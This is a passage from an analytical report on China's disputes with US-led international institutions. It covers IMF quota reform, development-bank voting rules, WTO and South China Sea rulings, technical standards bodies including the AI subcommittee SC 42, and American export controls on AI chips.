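Beijing then worked harder to raise the standing of its own currency, and the yuan joined the SDR basket in October 2016. The present central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, returned to the subject of the dollar in a Qiushi article, translated in *Pan Gongsheng on Reforming Global Financial Governace* (2025). American critics reply that China itself prevents the yuan from becoming an alternative. Atlantic Council's *The IMF’s boost to China’s currency is costing the world* (2026) argues that Chinese capital controls are helping to split the monetary system. Few central banks want to hold reserves in a currency they may not be able to move when they need it, so the controls that protected China in 1997 weaken its case for a larger monetary role.

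### Quota reform and the US Congress

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double total quotas and shift shares towards faster-growing economies. China would move from sixth place to third, and the United States would keep its veto. The Obama administration had negotiated the package, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect in January 2016. Many Republicans disliked committing more money to the IMF, especially while it was lending heavily in Europe. China announced plans for its own development bank in 2013, while the package was still awaiting approval by Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that observers widely cite China's frustration over its voting share as one reason for the bank.

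The next increase would leave members' shares unchanged. In December 2023 the IMF decided to raise every member's quota by half, to a total of about $960 billion, according to Caixin Global's *PBOC's Pan Says Reform of IMF Quota System Critical* (2025). *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, by the Bretton Woods Committee, an American group that supports the two lenders, recommends the increase to Americans partly because it preserves their veto. Members with 85 percent of quotas must consent before the increase can begin, as the IMF (2025) explains, so Washington can also delay this one, and it has done so. In May 2026 the fund's board moved the deadline for consent to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). In mid-October the Treasury was still seeking Congress's approval, as *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*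 (2026) reports.

This delay fits poorly with Beijing's charge that some countries obstruct reform to maintain their hegemony, because the 2023 increase does not reduce US influence. A general reluctance to fund international bodies better explains why Congress has delayed it. The charge is more convincing when applied to the increase's terms, since governments that wanted to keep their shares had good reason to prefer an increase that left every share unchanged.

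Another quota review should end in 2028. To prepare for it, the IMF (2026) published the Diriyah Guiding Principles in April 2026. The principles call for quota shares to better reflect members' positions in the world economy, "while avoiding excessive change" in any one member's share in a single review. That rules out catching up in one step for China, whose quota share falls furthest short of its economic position. A critic in Bretton Woods Project's *Strained multilateralism* (2026) warned that the principles might reinforce a broken system. The critic also disputed a few member states' view that talks must wait until the United States has ratified the last quota increase. At the World Bank, a separate review of shareholdings ended in 2026 without realignment, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026).

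### The formula, openness and debt

The members have had a formula for calculating quota shares since 2008. As the IMF sets it out, the ingredients are each member's share of world GDP, its openness to the world economy, the variability of its trade and capital flows, and its reserves:

Calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95, rescaled so that all shares add up to 100 percent.

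The IMF quota formula uses a blend of GDP at market exchange rates (60 percent) and at purchasing power parity (40 percent). An exponent, called the compression factor, slightly reduces the lead of the largest economies. Members use the formula as a guide for dividing new quotas, but they have never used it to redistribute all existing quotas.

Colodenco and colleagues calculated what would happen if they did. The American voting share would drop to 13.99 percent, and the United States would lose its veto. China's share would more than double to 13.84 percent, slightly too little for a veto. Many poorer countries would lose voting share, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, because their economies have grown more slowly than Asia's. Raising the number of basic votes would help most developing countries but would reduce China's share. At the IMF, a larger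 voice for China could therefore mean a smaller one for the developing world, and vice versa, although Chinese officials generally present the two as one cause.

The United States does not want to apply the present quota formula. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the IMF's steering committee in April 2026 that any future realignment "must be underpinned by a new quota formula", according to *Statement by Mr. Bessent* (2026). He also said that the case for future reviews must rest on whether the fund needs the resources. He has an obvious motive to replace the present formula, which would end the American veto, but the formula also has real faults. Colodenco and colleagues say its openness measure counts some cross-border flows twice, which benefits advanced economies. For example, a part that crosses a European border and comes back inside a finished car adds to trade both times. The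 Atlantic Council has criticised the reserves measure, on which China scores about 28 percent and the United States about 1 percent. The United States needs few foreign reserves because it issues the currency that other countries hold in reserve. Economists can improve the formula, but any version will favour some members over others.

American officials also use "openness" to mean markets free of state control. In October 2025 Bessent pressed both lenders to take a tougher line on China's state-driven economic practices (Reuters, *Bessent urges IMF, World Bank to take tougher line on China*, 2025). A year later he warned that the IMF risked "being sidelined" if it did not speak out about non-market policies and exchange rates. Pan had meanwhile urged the fund to oppose protectionism and to watch the advanced economies, including the United States, more closely (Jennings, *China presses IMF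 for quota reform, better surveillance of advanced economies*).

The European reply is about debt. France would support a limited shift of quotas towards the most underrepresented countries, but its finance minister, Roland Lescure, said in *Statement by Mr. Lescure* (2026) that a higher share should bring more responsibility for debt transparency and for making debt relief work. China is now the largest government lender to developing countries. The Congressional Research Service describes Chinese loan contracts with secrecy clauses and with collateral in offshore accounts that the creditor controls, and says Chinese lenders have blocked some debt restructurings. China did co-chair, with France, the creditor committees that eventually agreed on relief for Zambia and Ghana, though Zambia waited almost three years after its 2020 default for an agreement with its official creditors.

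China has also become an awkward borrower. It holds about $3.5 trillion in foreign exchange, and the World Bank confirmed in July 2026 that it would phase out lending to China by 2031 (AFP, *World Bank confirms plan to phase out China lending by 2031*, 2026). *China's World Bank journey hits lending limit* (Ma, 2026) reports that China's finance ministry wants to move from borrowing towards sharing knowledge.

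A Congressional Research Service briefing gives two main arguments for granting China more votes. Developing countries would trust the lenders more, and China would probably put in more money, as it already does in funds where larger contributions bring few or no votes. The argument against is China's behaviour inside the institutions. The briefing lists reports that Chinese officials blocked a World Bank study recommending reform of state-owned companies and pressed bank officials to improve China's rating in a prominent publication. They did this with about 6 percent of the votes, so limiting China's share is a weak safeguard against such pressure. South China Morning Post's *China calls for ‘critical’ IMF reforms to mirror economic prowess* quotes a similar worry from Rui Meng, a professor at a Shanghai business school, who said Beijing must ensure that its growing say does not become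 "another unfair dominance".

### Equal shares in Shanghai, a veto in Beijing

China helped found two development banks with quite different voting rules. The New Development Bank, which the five original BRICS members set up in Shanghai in 2015, gave each founder an equal share for a $10 billion subscription, although China's economy was larger than the other four combined. Press reports at the time said that Brazil and India had insisted on equality. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in January 2016, bases capital shares mainly on the size of members' economies, as the IMF does, and also gives every member an equal number of additional votes. China subscribed about $30 billion and holds 26.4 percent of the votes.

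| Lender | Largest share of votes | Votes needed for the biggest decisions | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | United States, 16.49% | 85% | United States |
| World Bank (main lending arm) | United States, 16.05% | 85%, plus three fifths of members, to amend the charter | United States |
| AIIB | China, 26.4% | 75%, plus two thirds of members | China |
| New Development Bank | Five founders, just under 20% each | Two thirds, plus four of the five founders | Nobody |

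The American figure for the World Bank comes from the World Bank's *United States* page. At the AIIB, capital increases, charter amendments and the election of the president all require 75 percent of the votes. China holds more than 25 percent, so it can reject any candidate for president. Both presidents so far have been Chinese. When the founders signed the charter in 2015, China had about 26 percent of the votes. A Chinese vice finance minister said that the veto was a natural result of the rules and that China had not sought it, and officials suggested that China's share would fall as more countries joined. Membership has since nearly doubled, but China's share is still above 25 percent.

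China does not object to vetoes as such. At the IMF it mostly asks for a larger voting share, and it has not made abolishing the 85 percent rule its main demand. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it leads, it adopted much the same design that gives Washington its veto at the IMF, and it holds a share just above the blocking point. Both governments can defend the design as protection for a big contributor's money.

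China will sometimes go without a veto, as it did at the New Development Bank, where it takes two founders acting together to block the biggest decisions. China had less money at stake there, the headquarters was in Shanghai, and the other founders would probably not have joined a bank that China controlled. Partners with enough influence to turn China down can therefore get equal treatment from it.

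Dependence on dollar finance has mattered more than votes at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) and the New Development Bank. In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, both banks put new business in Russia on hold, even though Russia was a founding shareholder in each and Beijing opposed Western sanctions. The banks raise much of their money from international investors, and lending to Russia would have endangered their credit ratings. The AIIB has its headquarters in Beijing and China holds a veto there, but the bank was still exposed to the power over financial networks that Chinese critics attribute to the United States.

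The AIIB faced a similar accusation in 2023, when its Canadian communications director resigned, alleging that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. Canada then suspended its participation. The bank denied the allegation and said an internal review had found no evidence for it.

### Losing at the WTO

Each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has one vote, though members nearly always decide by consensus. China joined in December 2001 after fifteen years of negotiation, on terms that discriminated against it. Other members could restrict surges of Chinese imports for twelve years under a looser test than for imports from other countries. They could also judge Chinese export prices against costs in a third country for fifteen years, which usually led to higher anti-dumping duties. China gave up most export taxes, which older members remained free to charge.

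China accepted unequal terms, most of them temporary, in return for a large and lasting gain, though by the foreign ministry's current standard it should have refused. Premier Zhu Rongji wanted outside commitments that would force inefficient state companies to change. Exporters needed secure access to the American market, where Congress had debated every year whether to keep normal tariffs for China.

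Membership also brought binding rulings. A panel hears a complaint, and the losing side could appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges. A ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, objects, so no single country can veto it. This makes a ruling even harder to stop than a chemical weapons inspection. If the loser does not change its policy, the winner may impose trade sanctions of equivalent value.

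Other World Trade Organization members have filed about fifty cases against China, and China has filed more than twenty of its own. When China has lost, it has usually changed the measure in dispute. After losing a case in 2014 over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, it scrapped its export quotas and taxes on them within months. It was slower to change its treatment of bank cards. In 2012 a panel rejected rules that favoured the state-backed network UnionPay, but the first American network did not begin processing yuan payments until 2020. After a case about films and publications, China agreed to admit more foreign films but kept its censorship, which the ruling had left in place.

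American officials say this record makes China look better than it should, because written rules are easier to challenge in WTO cases than informal orders and hidden subsidies. The penalty for losing was also fairly light. A ruling requires a government to change its policy but not to compensate for past harm, so it can keep an illegal measure in place through years of litigation. China also won important cases. In 2011 the Appellate Body held that state ownership alone does not make a company a "public body" whose cheap supplies count as subsidies. The US government saw this as judges inventing law, and it became one of the American complaints against the Appellate Body.

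From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment to the WTO's Appellate Body, and the Biden administration continued the policy. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing. In its June 2026 white paper, China's State Council Information Office accurately blames "a certain major power" for paralysing the system. In 2020 China voluntarily joined the European Union and others in a substitute arrangement for appeals. In July 2025 arbitrators under that arrangement ruled largely against China in a European case about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad.

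### Refusing the South China Sea award

China responded very differently to its best-known defeat outside trade, an arbitration the Philippines began in January 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified in 1996. China refused to appear or appoint an arbitrator. On 12 July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea on Chinese maps. It also found that none of the disputed Spratly Islands could generate an exclusive economic zone, the 200-nautical-mile belt in which a coastal state controls fishing and drilling. China declared the ruling "null and void".

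China had a serious legal argument against the tribunal's jurisdiction. The convention does not cover disputes over who owns an island, and it allows states to exclude disputes over sea boundaries, as China had done in 2006. Chinese lawyers said the Philippine claims were really about both. The tribunal replied that it could decide what kind of sea zone a rock generates without deciding who owns the rock. China had also accepted, when it ratified the convention, that the tribunal would settle any argument over its own jurisdiction. The legal objection explains why China contested the case but does not fully explain why it stayed away, since it could have appeared and argued against jurisdiction. It instead published a position paper, which the tribunal treated as a plea on jurisdiction.

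Chinese officials also attacked the choice of judges. The president of the law-of-the-sea tribunal, who was Japanese, named four of the five arbitrators, largely because China had declined to name one or to take part in choosing the others. A Chinese judge sat on the WTO's Appellate Body from 2008 until 2020, which may have made its rulings easier for China to accept.

Fear of retaliation explains more of the difference between China's response to WTO rulings and its response to the Philippines' arbitration win. A government that wins a WTO case can raise tariffs if the loser doesn't comply, while the Philippines could do very little. But retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because China chose to keep binding appeals by joining the substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body after that body stopped working. As the world's largest exporter of goods, China needs rules that other governments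 will also obey. It has no similar use for courts that decide maritime disputes with smaller neighbours, because it is stronger than they are in direct negotiations.

Whether China complies with a ruling probably depends most on the subject of the dispute. WTO rulings cost China money and reduced its control over particular industries. The 2016 award concerned waters that the party tells its citizens are theirs, and where the navy operates. In the film case, too, China made concessions on imports but not on censorship. Great powers commonly behave this way. The United States walked out of Nicaragua's case at the International Court of Justice over American support for armed rebels, and in 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. It has also never ratified the sea convention that it urges China to obey.

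On this evidence, Beijing could probably accept an AI authority whose judges ruled on market access or technical tests, at least if the rulings also bound the United States. It would be much less likely to accept rulings about military systems or about what a Chinese chatbot may say about the Communist Party. The dispute body that China has promoted most actively, the International Organization for Mediation, issues no rulings and instead helps governments negotiate when both sides agree to take part. Thirty-three countries signed its founding convention in Hong Kong in May 2025.

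## Technical standards and internet rules, 2003–2026

China already has an equal vote in the bodies that write technical standards, and the United States has no veto. Chinese complaints about these bodies concern who writes the drafts, who runs the meetings and whose products are already on the market.

### How a draft becomes a standard

Each country takes part in ISO and the IEC through one national body. China's is a government agency, the Standardization Administration of China. The American one, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit organization. The joint rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), lays down these main steps:

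1. **Proposal.** A national body, or another eligible proposer, asks a committee to start work. Two thirds of the active members voting must agree, and at least four or five of them must supply experts.
2. **Drafting.** The experts write a text in a working group, where they act in a personal capacity.
3. **Comments.** National bodies comment on successive drafts until the committee's chair judges that they have reached consensus.
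4. **Ballots.** All national bodies vote on the draft for 12 weeks, and usually again on a final text for six. It passes if two thirds of the active members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

If forty countries vote, eleven can stop a draft by voting against it. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments, so a government with a political objection must also give a technical reason.

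Much of the influence lies in the earlier steps. The proposer nominates the project leader and is expected to bring a first draft, so everyone else starts by asking for changes to that draft. The country that holds a committee's secretariat sets the agenda and nominates the chair, who serves for up to six years. Chairs have no vote and must set aside their national positions, but they decide whether an objection is serious enough to hold up a draft. Objectors have a right to be heard and can appeal.

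Patent royalties are another reason to join standards work early, although a company whose patented method becomes part of a standard must normally offer licences to everyone on "reasonable and non-discriminatory terms".

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, gives even more weight to whoever submits material. According to ITU guidance, expert groups work on texts that governments and companies submit. Only governments may vote, and they rarely do. In a tutorial for committee leaders, Campos (2022) recalled that a recent formal vote was the first in more than 25 years.

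### WAPI, 2003–2009

The first security system for Wi-Fi was easy to break, and in 2003 China produced its own replacement, the WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI). That December the government announced that all wireless networking equipment sold in China would have to use it. Foreign manufacturers could get the technology only by working with one of about two dozen Chinese firms the government had chosen. Cromer notes in *China's WAPI Policy* that the official reason was security, but finds it unclear whether WAPI was more secure.

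US Secretary of State Colin Powell and two colleagues wrote to China's vice premiers, calling the mandate a trade barrier and a dangerous precedent, according to IT World Canada's *US gov't voices opposition to China's WLAN standard*. Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom each said they would stop selling affected products in China after 31 May 2004, the Consortium Standards Bulletin reported. In April 2004, China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative.

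China then tried to make WAPI an international standard. Approval would have had legal value, because WTO rules presume that a technical regulation based on an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. WAPI's rival was 802.11i, the security standard of the IEEE, a US-based engineers' association that writes the standards behind Wi-Fi. When ISO moved WAPI to a slower track, the Chinese delegation walked out of a February 2005 meeting in Germany and accused ISO of favouritism, InformationWeek reported.

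Both proposals went to fast-track ballots, in which members vote on a finished text. In March 2006, 86 percent voted for 802.11i, and WAPI failed. Fierce Network's *802.11i gets favorable vote from ISO* attributes the result to most members' trust in the IEEE and to China's having developed WAPI in a closed process and made it incompatible with 802.11i. WAPI's encryption algorithm had also been secret until January 2006, so outside experts had little time to test it.

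CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006) reports that the Chinese standards group behind WAPI accused the American side of spreading false information and breaking ISO's ethical rules. A formal appeal alleged conspiracy and intimidation, but ISO kept the result. Li Jinliang, a Chinese telecommunications expert quoted in Softpedia's *China Accuses IEEE of Conspiracy Against WAPI*, made a better argument, which does not depend on misconduct. Li said WAPI lost because Intel dominated the market and a vote for WAPI might have hurt the owners of the existing technology. That is probably partly true, but countries that already had a lot of Wi-Fi equipment also had a legitimate reason to prefer the standard that worked with it.

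China tried again at ISO in 2009, when the China National Body told other members that it would not adopt 802.11i as a Chinese national standard. This attempt also failed. At home, regulators began approving Wi-Fi phones only if they also supported WAPI, and Apple added it to the iPhone in 2010. China's market was large enough to keep WAPI in use despite both defeats at ISO.

### Internet names and cyber sovereignty

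China objected to one government having control over internet names. Since 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, has coordinated the domain name system, which lets people use names instead of numerical addresses. At the time of the dispute, ICANN worked under contract to the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve changes to the master list of top-level domains such as .cn. Washington is not known to have used this power against another country, but in principle it could have. At a UN summit held in two parts, in 2003 and 2005, China and other governments asked for intergovernmental control instead. The United States refused, and the summit created only a discussion forum.

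The American contract expired in September 2016. Alexander (2026) writes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that this "defanged" the charge of American control. Alexander managed the transition for the US government and so has a stake in its success, but the claim is supported by ICANN's refusal in March 2022 to revoke Russia's domains at Ukraine's request. A Chinese critic can still object that ICANN remains subject to American law, including sanctions.

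The US government gave up its role on the condition that no intergovernmental body would take it over. Oversight went to a community of companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments, an arrangement known as the multi-stakeholder model. This met China's objection to American control but not its demand that governments be in charge.

That demand is part of the doctrine of cyber sovereignty, which Xi Jinping set out at a conference in Wuzhen in December 2015. The doctrine applies the foreign ministry's reading of sovereign equality to the internet, so it justifies both censorship at home and an equal say in governing it internationally. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) traces China's wariness of the American-brokered system to the 1990s, when Beijing had to accept norms it disliked.

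In 2012, 89 governments, including China's, signed revised telecommunications regulations in Dubai. The United States and most European countries refused, partly because they thought the text opened the way to more government control of the internet. Although the signatories were in the majority, the internet continued to run much as before, because the states, companies and engineers that ran most of it had not agreed to change it.

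Basu finds that developing countries have not broadly adopted the Chinese and Russian vision, although democracies such as India and Indonesia now also block content and shut down networks, mainly for domestic reasons. African governments proposed changes to how the ITU reviews the regulations just before its conference in Doha in November 2026, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Alexander nonetheless thinks open battles over the internet at the ITU are fading.

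### New IP

The most ambitious Chinese proposal concerned the Internet Protocol (IP), the common set of rules for addressing data and sending it between networks. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to begin designing a new kind of network (Internet Society, 2020). Huawei called its design "New IP". Its supporters argued that the existing internet, built for telephones and computers, would struggle with satellites, billions of connected devices and uses that cannot tolerate delay, such as holographic calls.

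The choice of the ITU was controversial. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body in which individual engineers write and test specifications, maintains the existing protocol. Its reply, *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020), disputed the technical case. It noted that billions of small devices were already online, that engineers had published work on satellite links in 1999, and that no new protocol could overcome the limit that the speed of light sets on delay. The proposals also described complex "translators" between networks as a problem, yet called for several kinds of address, which would make translators necessary. The IETF concluded that replacing the protocol from the top down would create "network islands", and noted that nobody had formally submitted the idea to it.

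European telecom operators also declined to support the plan. Their association, ETNO, said the need for a new protocol was unproven and objected to moving responsibility away from the IETF. These operators buy a lot of network equipment and had no obvious reason to protect American engineers. Human rights groups feared the design would help governments identify and disconnect users, which Huawei denied. According to the Internet Society, Huawei had renamed the proposal "Future Vertical Communications Networks" by July 2020. The ITU never adopted it as a replacement for IP.

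The IETF could defend its role because it had working software and the support of the people who ran networks. But its defenders were also incumbents, and incumbents would be expected to ask that proposals be brought to them. Huawei was not an outsider at the IETF, though, since its engineers were already among the most active writers of IETF documents.

### Discourse power and China's present weight

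Chinese officials call the larger aim institutional discourse power, the ability to shape agendas, rules and vocabulary inside international bodies. In the Chinese word for discourse power, *huayuquan*, *quan* can mean either a right or a power, so a demand for it may be a request to be heard or a plan to prevail. In October 2015 the party's Central Committee set an explicit goal of increasing China's institutional discourse power in global economic governance. The World Internet Conference (2025), a Beijing-based organization, uses the milder sense in a report on AI standards, warning that countries' unequal ability to take part makes standards less inclusive and widens the digital divide.

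Standards suited this goal because China could gain influence without first persuading Washington to give up votes. *China's rise as a standards power*, from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, quotes a Chinese saying that third-tier companies make products, second-tier companies make technology and first-tier companies make standards. The state organizes much of the effort. A vice minister chairs the national committee on information technology standards. In April 2026 the market regulator gave preliminary approval to eleven applications from Chinese institutions for IEC-related roles, three of them for the same secretariat, according to SESEC's *SAMR Announces Preliminary Approvals for Chinese Institutions Seeking Key IEC Roles* (2026).

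Clingendael's count for ISO in March 2025 shows China first in participation but third in secretariats:

| Country | Committees it takes part in | Secretariats it holds |
|---|---|---|
| China | 778 | 90 |
| Germany | 721 | 134 |
| United Kingdom | 702 | 76 |
| Japan | 665 | 84 |
| France | 651 | 82 |
| United States | 562 | 92 |

China's 90 secretariats were up from 68 in November 2021, when it ranked sixth, according to SESEC's *Participation in ISO*. China made 505 proposals to ISO and the IEC in 2025, about 16 percent more than the year before. Li's (2026) *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著*, citing the regulator's figures, reports that the two bodies published 285 Chinese-led standards that year, bringing the total to 1,183. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because most of the standards published in 2025 were proposed in earlier years.

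The total is still small beside the more than 30,000 ISO and IEC standards in force. Central and regional governments in China reportedly pay companies for leading work on standards, which encourages them to submit many proposals. Practitioners told Clingendael that these proposals are not always good and that their number sometimes slows committees down. At the ITU in 2019, Chinese companies submitted 830 specifications for wired communications, more than the next three countries combined, but the New IP proposal still failed there.

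Zhao Houlin, a Chinese engineer, led the ITU from 2015 to 2022. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded him and won re-election unopposed in November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. China kept its seat on the ITU's governing council.

Chinese proposals do best when they offer something that companies elsewhere want to use. In 2016 the industry group that writes mobile standards chose polar codes, an error-correction method that Huawei had backed, for part of 5G. It chose a rival method, which Qualcomm favoured, for the part that carries most of the data. Chinese internet users later attacked the computer maker Lenovo for initially supporting the rival. Chinese companies evidently do not always vote together, but they can face public criticism at home when they don't.

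China also spreads its standards outside standards committees. By September 2019 it had signed 90 cooperation agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions, according to Clingendael. Cronin and Lai (2026) warn in *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* that countries which buy Chinese AI systems, cloud services and standards together may become politically dependent on Beijing. The risk is real, but Basu points out that Washington's AI Action Plan also promotes American standards through infrastructure exports.

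### The committee on AI, and who would define danger

International AI standards come mainly from SC 42, a subcommittee of Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), the information technology committee that ISO and the IEC share. ANSI, the American standards body, provides the secretariat for both JTC 1 and SC 42. It put forward Wael William Diab, then a director at the Chinese company Huawei, to chair SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. The subcommittee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how organizations should manage AI risks, and auditors can certify companies against it.

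China is active in the parent committee too. It hosted JTC 1's November 2025 meeting in Chengdu and sent 29 delegates. According to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*, members created a Chinese-led group on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's structure, and re-elected Chinese convenors for smart cities and drones. But ANSI's *Impact Report 2025* highlights stronger American leadership of JTC 1, whose chair from 2027 to 2029 will come from Microsoft. China is an important participant in AI standards but does not control them.

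An AI authority that certified models or defined danger thresholds would face the same contest over drafting, with more at stake. If it required licences for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, the rule would first affect the companies with the most chips, which are mostly American. Chinese developers, whom export controls keep short of advanced chips, could stay below the threshold for longer. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would depend on the choice of tests, and the laboratories with the most testing experience would probably write the first draft. Governments would also disagree about what counts as danger, since Chinese regulators treat some political content as a safety problem.

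The drafters would settle most of this before such a text reached a vote. Beijing and Washington would therefore probably care at least as much about the secretariat, the drafting group and the choice of chair as about their share of the votes. Under ISO's voting rule, either could stop a draft by persuading just over a quarter of the voters to reject it. A government that lost could take its own text to another body, and China now has WAICO, whose tasks include aligning standards.

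Secrecy would make agreement harder. A certifier might have to hide its test questions so that developers could not train models to pass them. Governments outside the drafting group would then have to trust results they could not check. China asked for similar trust when it offered other countries WAPI with a secret algorithm. Chinese and American experts could address this by writing and running the confidential tests together, though each side would then learn something about what the other considers dangerous.

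## Export controls on technology, 1996–2026

China can dispute technical standards within the committees that write them, but it has no seat in most of the groups whose members decide what advanced technology to sell abroad. Since 2018, decisions by those members and by Washington have become the central grievance in Chinese writing about American power.

### How supplier regimes work

COCOM, the Cold War embargo committee, closed in 1994. Two years later its former members joined Russia and others in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is weaker because it lacks COCOM's rule that any member could veto another's sale.

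A regime's control list describes goods by measurable limits. For example, the strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence, and officials consider who the buyer is, what the item is for and whether someone might divert it. Governments also tell each other about refusals, so that a refused buyer cannot simply try another supplier. Because the regimes decide by consensus, any one member can block a new list entry or keep a country out.

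| Regime | Began | What it controls | Members | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Reactors, fuel and related equipment | 48 | Member since 2004 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, rockets, drones and their parts | 35 | Applied in 2004, refused |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics | 42 | Outside |

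To prepare its application to the missile regime, China promised in 2000 not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it published a control list close to the regime's own. The United States and other members still turned it down because Chinese companies were selling missile-related goods to countries such as Iran. The objection had substance, since Washington had sanctioned several of those companies. But the refusal left China following much of a list it had no part in writing.

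China has behaved like any other established member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group exists because India used a civilian reactor to make material for its first nuclear test in 1974. In 2008 the United States persuaded the members to exempt India from their ban on nuclear sales, although India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chinese writers reasonably call this a double standard. Since 2016 China has used the consensus rule to keep India out of the group, on the ground that India has not signed the treaty. But China has also built reactors in Pakistan, which has not signed either. China argues that it made that deal before it joined the group.

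Wassenaar matters most for chips, but it has become hard to update because Russia, a member, has blocked many new entries since invading Ukraine in 2022. The United States and some of its partners have responded by adopting matching national controls without a Wassenaar decision, for instance on quantum computers. Joining Wassenaar would therefore give China less influence over chip controls today than it would have ten years ago.

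### The Entity List

American export controls anger Beijing the most. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive American goods, and its default is to refuse licences for many of them. In February 2015 it listed four Chinese supercomputing institutions, including the National University of Defense Technology, because it believed they were using American processors for work on nuclear explosions. Few people outside China would dispute that this was a security reason.

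The reasons in some later cases were more mixed. In October 2018 the department listed Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed start-up that planned to make memory chips. It argued that the company's output, probably based on American technology, threatened the long-term viability of American firms that supply the US military. The department was thus treating a competitor's success as a danger to security. An American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage in 2024. In 2019 the department listed the camera maker Hikvision and several AI companies on human rights grounds, over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

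The case of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, shows how quickly a penalty could become a bargaining chip. ZTE had illegally sold American technology to Iran and North Korea, then broken the settlement that followed. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut the company off from American suppliers, and it almost closed. President Trump wrote that too many jobs in China were at risk. ZTE agreed to a $1 billion fine and, within three months of the ban, was buying from American suppliers again.

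The restrictions that the US Commerce Department placed on Huawei in May 2019 covered only goods that came from the United States or contained enough American parts, so Huawei could still order its own chip designs from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. In 2020 the department closed this gap by expanding its foreign direct product rule, which can apply American law to a chip made in Taiwan if American software or machinery helped to produce it. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, whose smartphone sales then collapsed.

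### From named companies to a whole country

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed controls on China as a country, having previously relied mainly on lists of companies. The new rules required licences to export the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. They also barred American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without permission. The foreign direct product rule extended the controls to goods made abroad. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the essential equipment, added their own controls in 2023.

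The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 2022 limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that also exchanged data very quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 the department dropped the test for link speed, so those chips needed licences too.

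The United States then both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created worldwide licensing tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, but by August it had allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25 percent share.

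Chinese companies had been able to avoid the chip controls by renting computing power in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent. The same threshold applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. It equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and facilities that work as one network count together. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

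The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear the chips will be diverted to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. The rule formally removes most of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main provisions includes no change to the policy on H200 sales.

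This rule fits the Chinese critique closely because it depends on the nationality of a customer's parent company rather than on anything the customer has done, and because it applies on the territory of governments that did not agree to it. The United States can answer that a control that ended at China's border would achieve little, since a Chinese company could train the same model in Malaysia as in Shanghai.

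### Pax Silica

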